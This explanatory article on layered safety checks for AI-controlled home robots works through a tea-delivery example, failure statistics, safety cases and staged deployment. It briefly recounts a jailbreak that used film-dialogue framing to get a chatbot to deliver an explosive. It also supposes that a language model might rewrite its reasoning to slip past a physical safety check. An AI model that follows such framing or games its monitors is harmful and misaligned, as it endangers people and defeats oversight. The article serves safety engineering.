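A single fault or condition can defeat several safeguards, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The cause can be a power cut, a faulty software update or a mistaken assumption. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (Sakharov, 2026) describes a 2008 accident at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, in which an electrical fault released several tonnes of helium into the tunnel. The flow was well above the worst case in an earlier risk analysis. Safeguards designed for the same worst case can all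 fail when something worse happens.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *From bits to atoms*, a survey of robot safety, that failures rarely stay in the layer where they begin. For example, if an attacker corrupts the robot's estimate of its position, a check on the meaning of its plan may find nothing wrong.

### Holes that line up

The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. The holes in each slice are the conditions in which that safeguard fails, and an accident happens only when holes in all the slices line up. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, apply this model to methods for making AI systems safe. They argue that a crucial question for the field is how much the methods' failures overlap.

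Layers can fail together more often than chance would predict, even when they share no part such as a camera. The computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson showed this for software in a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Working separately, students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million test cases. Two or more programs failed on 1,255 of these cases, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. The programs shared no code, but some cases were hard for many of the programmers.

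Redundancy was still useful, because in most cases where any program failed, only one did. But multiplying the programs' failure rates would have been the wrong way to calculate the benefit.

The same can happen with safeguards that share no parts. Suppose 90% of dangerous situations are easy and each safeguard misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard, such as a child under a blanket, and each safeguard misses 91% of those. Each safeguard then misses 10% overall. Even if their misses are independent within each group, three safeguards let through

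0.9 × 0.01³ + 0.1 × 0.91³ = 7.5%

A formula that works whether or not safeguards are independent is

share let through = m₁ × (m₂ among dangers the first missed) × (m₃ among dangers the first two missed)

The later rates are the ones that matter, but they are usually missing from a product's data sheet. To measure them, testers must run all the safeguards on the same dangerous situations and record which ones each safeguard misses. This takes far more work than testing each safeguard alone. About 100 staged dangers are enough for a rough estimate of a 10% miss rate, but showing directly that the whole system lets through less than 0.1% takes 2,995 staged dangers without a miss. A manufacturer that assumes the safeguards fail independently can skip most of those tests, so a buyer should ask what evidence supports that assumption.

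### Making safeguards more independent

The most direct remedy for the blinded camera is a different kind of sensor. Suppose engineers replace one of the three camera-based safeguards with a laser scanner that also misses 10% of dangers but isn't affected by the sun. When the camera is blind, the scanner still catches 90% of dangers, so the share let through falls from 5% to about 0.5%. Adding a fourth camera-based safeguard instead would have left it at 5%. Even a scanner that missed 30% of dangers would reduce it to 1.6%. Dung and Mai similarly advise that researchers should often favour a method that fails differently over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions as the rest.

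With the better scanner, the tea robot would cause about 0.008 injuries a year, just within the limit. But the scanner can also fail, for example because of reflections, and neither sensor could detect a child hidden behind the sofa.

| Shared cause | Way to separate the safeguards | What they may still share |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor is blind or badly calibrated | Combine a camera with a laser scanner and contact sensors | Objects that hide the child from both camera and scanner |
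| One learned model misjudges the scene | Combine a learned check with a fixed distance limit and a lid on the cup | Hazards that nobody listed |
| A computer freezes or loses power | Give the emergency stop its own controller and power supply | Wiring, heat or water damage |
| A faulty update changes everything | Update safeguards separately from the task model, starting with a few robots | The team that writes and tests both updates |

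Using a different language model for each layer makes the layers only partly independent, since the models may share training data. Bensalem and colleagues add that the layers examine the same plan. They suggest basing the movement safeguard on a separate physical model of the robot, with no parameters taken from the language model.

Sakharov describes a similar separation at ATLAS, one of the collider's large detectors. Its safety system has redundant parts and can shut equipment down automatically, without relying on the system that runs the detector day to day. For a home robot, the equivalent would be an emergency stop that works even when the planner has crashed. Such a stop is harder to design for a balancing robot, which would fall if it switched off.

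Engineers can look for shared causes of failure by creating faults on purpose. They can cover the camera, disconnect the network or enter a wrong position for the child in the map, and see which safeguards still work. A few such tests may reveal a dependence between safeguards that would not show up in thousands of ordinary deliveries, although the tests cover only the faults someone has thought of.

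### Testing the layers one at a time

Two simulation studies compare results with safeguards switched on and off. In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) turn written laboratory rules, such as which chemicals must not mix, into checks on a robot's actions. They tested versions of the system with different safeguards switched on, making 30 attempts with each version at a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour.

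| Version | Violations per attempt | Collisions per attempt | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 2.8 | 1.9 | 10% |
| Planning check alone, and chemistry check alone | 1.5 in one case, 2.1 in the other | 1.3 and 1.6 | 10% and 20% |
| Risk scoring alone | 2.5 | 2.1 | 10% |
| Action filter alone | 0.9 | 0.7 | 30% |
| Full system | 0.6 | 0.5 | 40% |

The action filter, which limits the arm's position and speed, removed 68% of violations by itself, and the full system removed 79%. If each part had removed the same share of violations in combination as it did alone, the full system would have left 0.3 violations per attempt instead of 0.6. The safeguards therefore seem to catch many of the same violations. This estimate is rough because each version had only 30 attempts, and the filter and the full system differed by only three successful attempts.

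The scoring may also make the system look safer than it is. The paper's main text describes the scoring program as independent of the safeguards, but the appendix describes replaying each attempt through the same kind of checks that the system uses. A danger that no check covers would then not count as a violation.

Another test in the paper shows how large that gap can be. Yang and colleagues replayed 70 dangerous scenarios, and their system caught 41. With a perfect translation of the written rules, it caught 54. Every version missed the remaining 16 because the software had no type of check for those hazards, which included reactions that give off heat. A second copy of the system would have missed them too.

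The paper's abstract also reports that unsafe events fell from 39.5% with an untrained rule translator to 23.8% with the finished one. This drop therefore doesn't measure what the layers add.

Temel (2026), in *CT-SAFR*, reports a larger improvement. A language model controls a simulated warehouse robot and writes out its reasoning before each decision. Four layers examine the result:

- The structural layer looks for gaps and circular steps in the reasoning.
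- The physical layer tests the proposed action against fixed limits, such as staying 1.5 m from an active worker.
- The semantic layer looks for contradictions and invented facts, and has the model reason through the problem five times to see whether the answers agree.
- The display layer presents the reasoning and any warnings to a human operator.

The share of unsafe outputs fell from 18.3% without the layers to 2.4% with all of them. Temel also tested different combinations of layers. The figures in the last column below are calculated as if each layer removed the same share of unsafe outputs in combination as it does alone.

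| Layers switched on | Unsafe outputs | Prediction if layers are independent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.3% | – |
| Structural | 14.5% | – |
| Physical | 9.3% | – |
| Semantic | 11.2% | – |
| Structural and physical | 12.7% | 7.4% |
| Structural and semantic | 9.2% | 8.9% |
| Physical and semantic | 5.8% | 5.7% |
| All | 2.4% | 4.5% |

In Temel's table, the physical layer alone left 9.3% of outputs unsafe, but adding the structural layer raised the figure to 12.7%. This is odd because either layer can reject an output, so a second check shouldn't let more unsafe outputs through. Temel doesn't comment on the increase. If each version faced a separate set of 500 scenarios, the size of Temel's test set, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve. The structural layer could also make the model rewrite its reasoning into versions that are better at getting past the physical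 check. Or the table may contain a mistake.

The odd figure affects which layer looks most important. Removing the semantic layer raises unsafe outputs by 10.3 percentage points, more than removing any other layer. If the structural and physical layers had instead left 7.4% of outputs unsafe, as predicted, removing the semantic layer would have raised unsafe outputs by only 5 points. The physical layer would then rank as the most valuable, whether each layer was tested alone or removed from the full system.

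Temel has other discrepancies. It credits the display layer with 15% of the problems caught, but the unsafe rate stays at 2.4% when that layer is removed. According to a note, the layer affects how fast operators respond, not what the system detects. The paper also gives a combined detection rate of 96.4%, a weighted average of each layer's results on its own type of problem. If the full system had caught 96.4% of unsafe outputs in the main trial, only about 0.7% would have remained, not 2.4%.

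The overall reduction could still be real, since the gap between 18.3% and 2.4% is too large to be due to chance. But the evidence for what each layer contributes is weak, and the overall result needs independent replication. A better test would run every combination of layers on one fixed set of recorded outputs. An extra check could then only lower the number of unsafe outputs or leave it unchanged, so an increase would point to an error in the test.

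### What extra layers cost

When safeguards work one after another, their delays add up. Temel's four layers take 12, 45, 380 and 25 milliseconds, or 462 in total. In that time, a robot moving at one metre per second travels 46 cm. For routine tasks, Temel uses only the structural and physical layers, which together take 57 milliseconds. Running checks in parallel would reduce the delay to that of the slowest check but would require more computing power. In *LabGuard*, the full system lengthened each pouring cycle from 24.1 to 27.4 seconds.

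False rejections add up as well. An action goes ahead only if every safeguard approves it, so safe actions face the arrangement in which every part must work:

share of safe actions refused = 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × (1 − f₃)

The false rejection rates of Temel's three automatic layers are 1.2%, 0.3% and 3.1%, which combine to 4.6%. If the tea robot needed approval for each of its six steps, about 24% of deliveries would involve at least one false rejection. In a 50-step task, the figure would be 90%.

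Engineers could instead require several safeguards to object before the robot stops. The table assumes three independent safeguards that each miss 10% of dangers and wrongly reject 5% of safe actions.

| Safeguards that must object | Dangers let through | Safe actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Any two | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three | 27.1% | 0.01% |

Requiring two objections cuts false rejections by a factor of 20 but lets through 28 times as many dangers. This could suit a robot that sorts socks. If a robot is carrying hot tea near a child, one objection should be enough to make it slow down or choose another route, even if the tea arrives late.

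Extra safeguards can increase useful work. In Temel's simulation, they raised task completion from 91.2% to 94.7%, which the paper attributes to catching errors before they led to failed actions and lengthy recoveries.

People also change their behaviour when automatic safeguards work well. An operator who stays alert when errors appear every few minutes may stop looking when they appear once a month, which human-factors researchers call automation complacency. Suppose the automatic layers miss 10% of dangers and an alert operator misses 10% of the remainder, so that 1% get through. Better layers then cut their miss rate to 1%, but the operator relaxes and misses half of what remains. The share that gets through falls to 0.5%, instead of the 0.1% expected with an alert operator. If the operator stopped watching altogether, 1% would get through, the same as before the layers improved.

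Temel found that operators using the display responded in 4.7 seconds on average instead of 12.3, and made the right decision 94% of the time instead of 78%. But all 50 scenarios called for an intervention, so the test doesn't show how the same people would perform after a week in which nothing went wrong. Employers can stage occasional false emergencies to measure this and keep operators in practice.

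### Separate safeguards or safety trained into the model

Developers can also try to train the task model to behave safely, which would leave fewer dangers for other safeguards to catch. Kim and colleagues describe the case for this in their paper on modular guardrails. Training can bring a model's behaviour much closer to what users intend, and some researchers want safety to be a goal from the start of training, so that it shapes how the model represents the world.

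A model that chooses safe movements itself should also avoid the unfamiliar arm positions that a separate filter can push a robot into. It adds no delay and can use all the information it has about the scene, whereas a distance limit doesn't account for whether a cup holds hot tea or cold water.

Kim and colleagues nevertheless argue that separate safeguards are necessary. Without them, nothing stops a trained model's mistake in an unfamiliar situation from reaching the motors. Catastrophes are also rare in training data, so the model learns least about the worst cases. Engineers can test and update a separate safeguard without retraining the whole model. Kim and colleagues want several specialised safeguards because a collision filter can't judge whether handing someone a knife is appropriate, and a model that can is too slow to prevent a collision.

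In *Beyond alignment* (*Science Robotics*, April 2026), Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues argue for layered safeguards that take account of context, because people can trick AI-controlled robots into unsafe actions. In an example from Penn Engineering's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), an article from the university where several of them work, someone persuaded a chatbot to deliver an explosive device by presenting the instructions as film dialogue. A trick like this is a common-cause failure because it defeats the planner and its trained-in caution together.

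In the same article, the researchers recommend training the model on data that includes information about safety. They also recommend explicit written rules for the model and checkpoints at several stages of the robot's work. The disagreement is over whether safety training can be enough on its own.

Bensalem and colleagues claim to prove that a single model can't keep a robot safe. They argue that safety requires checks at three stages, because a robot can check its instructions before it observes the room, its surroundings only after it has observed them, and its movements only while it moves. The point about timing is convincing, but one model that runs throughout the task could make all three checks. Bensalem and colleagues accept this, but reply that such a model would contain the same three stages, hidden where nobody could test them separately. Their argument therefore shows that separate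 layers are easier to certify, but not that a single model must be unsafe.

The strongest reason to keep some safeguards outside the model is that safety trained into it depends on the same model that makes the mistakes. Combining several training methods may not solve this. Dung and Mai compared seven methods for training or designing safe AI systems and tentatively concluded that they fail in many of the same conditions. Their analysis is theoretical and concerns advanced AI in general, not robots.

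A test described earlier suggests that training and a separate check can complement each other well. In the simulated drone tasks by Wu and colleagues, a planner with neither failed 94.8% of the time. Training alone reduced this to 19.2%, and blocking forbidden actions alone to 22.2%. If the two worked independently, using both would leave 4.5% of tasks failing, and the measured figure was 4.8%. For the robot arm, the predicted figure was 5.8% and the measured figure was 6.4%.

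Both results are close to what we'd expect if the layers were fully independent, unlike those from *LabGuard*, probably because training and blocking work in different ways. But the planner was small and old, and the tasks had explicit rules for the software to enforce. When no rule covers a hazard, the separate check can't help, and safety depends on what the model has learned and on physical measures such as the lid on the cup.

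## Deciding on deployment and keeping the evidence valid

Before the tea robot may enter a home, someone has to judge whether the evidence, including the estimates of injuries and miss rates, is good enough. Safety engineers set out the reasons in a safety case, a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use.

### The safety case

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A robot's case also needs conditions under which it lapses, because the robot's software and surroundings change. For scalds, the case might look like this:

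| Part | Content for the tea robot |
|---|---|
| Claim | Software version 4.1, with a two-fingered gripper and a lidded cup of cooled tea, scalds fewer than 0.01 people per robot per year in single-storey homes. |
| Argument | The lid and the cooler tea make most spills harmless, and two safeguards with different sensors catch most of the rest. |
| Evidence | Laboratory spill tests, staged encounters with a dummy while both safeguards run, and records from supervised homes |
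| Lapses if | The model, gripper, type of home or instructions change, near misses double, or anyone is scalded. |

With the lid and cooler tea, the earlier calculation gave 0.146 harmful spills per robot per year before any safeguard acted. To meet the claim, the two safeguards together can miss at most 6.8% of these. Two safeguards that each miss 10% stay within this limit if a shared cause defeats both in 5% of dangerous situations, but not if it does so in 8%. The evidence that the safeguards rarely fail together therefore needs the closest review. Falls need a separate claim and argument.

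*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that the main claim should state who may authorise the robot's actions and what risk is acceptable. In their survey of long tasks, Kim and colleagues point to existing models for such arguments, including UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous systems. They want developers to tie safety evidence to explicit claims instead of reporting only benchmark scores.

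### Releasing the robot in stages

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends starting physical trials with conservative limits and harmless materials, which for the tea robot means cold water. The next trials are supervised by experts, with stopping conditions fixed in advance, and later ones introduce faults deliberately. The robot should work unattended for longer periods only after these trials.

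The plan below is illustrative, but its second stage takes two thresholds from *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for authorising robots. *ARC* would let a care-home robot work with less supervision after 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in total.

| Stage | Conditions | Hours | Needed to move on | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced | Cold water, dummies, nobody inside the fence | 300 | 299 staged encounters without a failure | The robot touches a dummy |
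| Supervised near people | Cooled tea in a lidded cup, an attendant in the room with a stop button | 400 | At most one intervention | There is a near miss or any injury |
| Less supervision | The same tea, a remote operator on call | 1,200 | No interventions | There is a near miss or any injury, or a safeguard is off |

A 400-hour trial can't measure such a low intervention rate precisely. If interventions occur at random, these are a robot's chances of passing:

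| True interventions per 100 hours | Chance of at most one in 400 hours |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.25 | 74% |
| 0.5 | 41% |
| 1 | 9% |

A robot that needs twice as much help as the limit allows would pass two times in five. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.25 interventions per 100 hours takes about 1,200 hours without an intervention, which is why the third stage is so long. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as informed proposals that nobody has validated.

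These stages reveal even less about injuries. After 400 hours without one, a tester can rule out only rates above one per 133 hours. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a paper on laboratory robots, suggests granting more autonomy after a run of incident-free work, typically "hundreds of successful operations". Three hundred such operations would show an incident rate below 1%, which could still mean up to 73 incidents a year for a robot serving 7,300 drinks. The hours of testing show whether the robot can work steadily and reveal common unexpected problems, but the claim about scalds still depends on the laboratory and dummy tests.

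Some of Eide and Holt's stopping rules are automatic. A minor injury or near miss suspends the robot's permission, and an injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person, revokes it. This takes the decision away from a company that may have commercial reasons to keep the robot running.

Agility's humanoid, Digit, is moving from fenced work to work near people. Clubic's *Agility dévoile Digit 5, un robot humanoïde* reports the company's claim that earlier models worked for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, with physical barriers between them and the staff. Even if the robots had no dangerous failures, those hours would show only that the failure rate is below one per 21,700 hours. Because of the barriers, they also provide little evidence of how a Digit behaves when someone walks up to it.

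The new model, Digit 5, is meant to work without barriers. If someone comes too close, a separate safety controller makes it steer round them, stop or sit down. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, an interview from before the launch, Agility's chief executive said the company had solved the problem of working safely near people. Its technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, was more cautious in TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, referring to a safety case the company was still building. techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage* reports that early access should begin in the first half of 2027 and general sales by the end of that year. The international standard for such robots is due to be published after that.

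### What to record in service

Once the robot is working, its records show whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

| Record | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Interventions, with their cause and length | Tasks the robot can't finish alone | The owner quietly straightens a cup and reports nothing. |
| Near misses | Danger before anyone is hurt | The robot doesn't log a child it never detected. |
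| Safe stops | Faults and hazards the robot handled properly | More stops could mean more danger or a more sensitive sensor. |
| False rejections | Work lost to overcautious safeguards | The robot can't tell which of its stops were unnecessary. |
| Safeguards switched off | Hours in which the safety case doesn't apply | Someone bypasses a sensor without changing its setting. |

The definitions have to be precise enough for two people to count the same events. *Habilis-β* (2026) records an intervention whenever a robot exceeds the time limit for a task or an operator aborts the task. Identifying false rejections requires human judgement. A reviewer could check recordings of 100 randomly chosen stops to estimate the share that were unnecessary to within about ten percentage points.

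Switching a safeguard off makes it miss more dangers, especially if it is off when danger is most likely. If a scanner misses 10% of dangers when it is on and is off for a random 5% of dangers, it misses 14.5% overall. But an annoyed owner is most likely to switch it off when a child keeps triggering it. If it is off for 30% of dangers, it misses 37% overall. Because false rejections annoy owners, a record of them can give early warning that owners will disable a safeguard.

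*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends logging tasks completed unsafely, repeated retries and failed recoveries, along with the software version and the proposed and executed actions. If the clocks are synchronised, investigators can then work out whether the model, the filter or the brakes failed first. According to the survey, a record without injuries may be due to light use, careful operators, poor reporting or luck.

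### When a change voids earlier results

A safety case covers the robot that engineers tested. The next table shows how four common changes would affect the tea robot's safety case.

| Change | Results that lapse | Results that usually survive | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| New task model | Success and spill rates, and the miss rate of any monitor that reads the model's internal features | Laboratory tests of the lid and the scanner's stop | Deliveries, staged encounters and failure detection |
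| New gripper | Grasping and spill rates, contact forces, and the shape that the safety filter protects | Translation of instructions into rules | Grasping, force, clearance and braking with a full load |
| New site | Object recognition, the frequency of hazards and the false rejection rate | Failure rates of relays and brakes | Mapping, sensor coverage and supervised hours on site |
| New instructions or users | Translation accuracy and thresholds set from earlier examples | Braking distance and force limits | Translation, refusals and requests for clarification |

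Some changes to a robot affect more of its safety case than they first appear to. Clubic reports that Digit 5 can change its own gripper, so its safety case has to cover every tool and the changeover itself. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests looking at the interfaces between components. If a new component meets the guarantees that the rest of the system relies on, engineers may need to recheck only that component. If those guarantees change, several other claims may no longer hold. For example, a new camera that reports the child's position 0.2 seconds later than the old one would void the filter's safety margin, even if its images were sharper.

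*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) proposes reopening the claims affected by a change to make retesting manageable. Engineers rank these claims by importance for safety and the cost of new evidence, then choose a proof, simulation or manual review for each.

An update can raise a robot's average success rate and still make it more dangerous. Suppose the old model passes 95 of 100 scenarios and the new one passes 97 of the same 100. The new model may have corrected four old failures and introduced two others, both with a child in the robot's path. *RoboLineage* (2026) therefore compares each new model with its predecessor trial by trial, recording safety problems and the phase in which failures occur. Its software then recommends deploying the model, holding it back, rolling back to an older version or collecting more data, but a person has to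 confirm any deployment or rollback.

Frequent updates also limit what a test can show. A single tea robot updated monthly could never complete the 150 days of flawless deliveries needed to show 99.9% success for one version, but ten test robots could do so in 15 days. A robot that keeps learning in the home has no fixed version to test, and Eide and Holt limit how much autonomy such robots may have. They also rule out using evidence from a care home to justify the same level of autonomy in a private household.

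### Two proposals for grading readiness

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence*, published in July 2026, grades the claim about a robot on a scale from T0 to T5:

- T0: nobody has established a claim, as with a selective demonstration.
- T1: the robot performs narrow, mostly predefined actions within physical limits and under continuous supervision.
- T2: it performs selected skills with monitoring, but still depends on timely human help.
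- T3: it handles a whole task under validated conditions and asks for help before it is too late.
- T4: it deals with a defined set of foreseeable failures without immediate human help.
- T5: its developers and operators keep the claim valid as models, tasks and conditions change.

Ando's *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, published the following month, argues against a single score and proposes a profile covering the robot's abilities, its technical reliability, the human work around it, and safety and governance. A short "deployment-evidence card" would report the results and list the questions nobody had tested.

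| | Graded levels | Deployment-evidence profile |
|---|---|---|
| Result | One level for a particular robot, task and setting | Separate results for each dimension |
| Effect of a serious weakness | The level can't exceed that of the weakest safety-critical dimension | Failing one of five critical gates, such as safety or security, can block deployment |
| Human work | Supervision, handovers and intervention | Also setup, training, remote operation and mental workload |
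| Numerical thresholds | Left to each field of use | Left to each field of use |
| Practical trial | None reported | None reported |

Both proposals stop a good average from hiding a serious weakness. In Eide and Holt's example, an imaginary care robot has a weighted average of 857 points but scores 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the required 750. Under the T-levels, a tea robot whose emergency stop needed the household's internet connection could not reach T4, whatever its success rate.

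The levels are easier to compare, but without numerical thresholds, two assessors could assign the same robot different levels. Ando's card is more useful for now because a manufacturer can write "not measured" without waiting for agreed thresholds. He also proposes testing the framework by checking whether profiles from the start of a pilot predict later interventions and failures. He acknowledges that no large-scale validation exists.

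### What people infer from a success rate

Buyers are more likely to see a robot's success rate than its safety case. For *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) recruited 112 people online and kept 101 after exclusions. Each participant judged 16 kitchen tasks that robot arms had attempted in published research.

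Before each task, participants saw up to four pieces of information: the robot's estimated success rate, its most likely failure, and the corresponding results for a similar task. The estimates were actually real test results. Participants then watched a success or a failure, chosen at random according to the task's real success rate.

Higher success rates made people more confident in the robot and more comfortable with it doing the task at home. But when participants were most confident that the robot would succeed, the estimated success rate they had seen averaged only about 76%. Sheidlower and colleagues suggest that people may take such a figure to mean more than it does. At that rate, a robot that attempts 20 deliveries a day would fail about five times daily.

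Of the four kinds of information, only the estimated success rate significantly improved predictions, and participants who saw it were right 61.9% of the time. Always predicting the more likely outcome would have been right about 76% of the time. The gap may be partly due to the scoring, which counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure. Most of the rates also came from only five attempts, so participants might read "4/5 times, or 80%" when the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 38% to 96%.

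Most participants found descriptions of failures useful, but the descriptions didn't make them more comfortable. When asked what other information they wanted, 38 requested more of the same kinds, and others asked about the robot's strength and speed, the effect of different surroundings, and how bad a failure could be. In a second study, 14 people watched a robot put soup cans on a shelf in a university lobby. One wanted to know whether a failure would "damage anything or anyone".

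No one can answer that question from a success rate. Sheidlower and colleagues recommend reporting both the most common and the worst failures. A buyer of the tea robot could then read that its most common failure is not finding the cup, and that its worst failure in 1,000 attempts was dropping a cup beside a dummy.

### Who bears the risk of rare failures

*Embodied AI in Action* (Li, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) summarises a panel of robotics and vehicle experts who argued that developers can't list every situation a robot will meet. For example, a test plan may not include a child hiding under a blanket, but robots in a thousand homes will probably encounter one. The panel wanted simulation, runtime monitoring and fallbacks alongside data from real operation, and said that reliable performance often requires learning from repeated use.

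The objection is that the people in those homes bear the risk while the developer learns. The buyer may have agreed to this, but the child and the visitors haven't. *Acceptable Misalignment* (2026) treats introducing a robot as a "social experiment" and proposes starting inside an organisation, where it is clear who is affected, who sets the rules and who can stop the trial. This makes the risk easier to control, but a care-home resident may find it hard to refuse, and the results don't carry over to family homes.

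Small trials put fewer people at risk but can miss rare failures. If the tea robot's true injury rate were 0.146 per year, nearly 15 times the limit, ten robots would have only an 11% chance of injuring anyone in a month. A thousand robots would injure about 12 people in the same month, which would make the problem obvious. Near misses could reveal it sooner. If there were 50 near misses for every injury, the ten robots would have about six in that month.

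Large numbers of deliveries help show how reliable a robot is only if companies also publish its failures. Eide and Holt cite a company report that a robot called Moxi has made more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries. Records of that many deliveries could reveal failures as rare as one in 400,000, but the total comes without a count of failures or interventions.

Learning in the field is easiest to justify when a failure can do little harm. If a robot carries lukewarm tea in a cup with a locked lid, its developer can learn from a thousand homes how often it drops the cup, though some carpets will get wet. The developer of a heavy two-legged robot should learn how often it falls before letting people within its reach.
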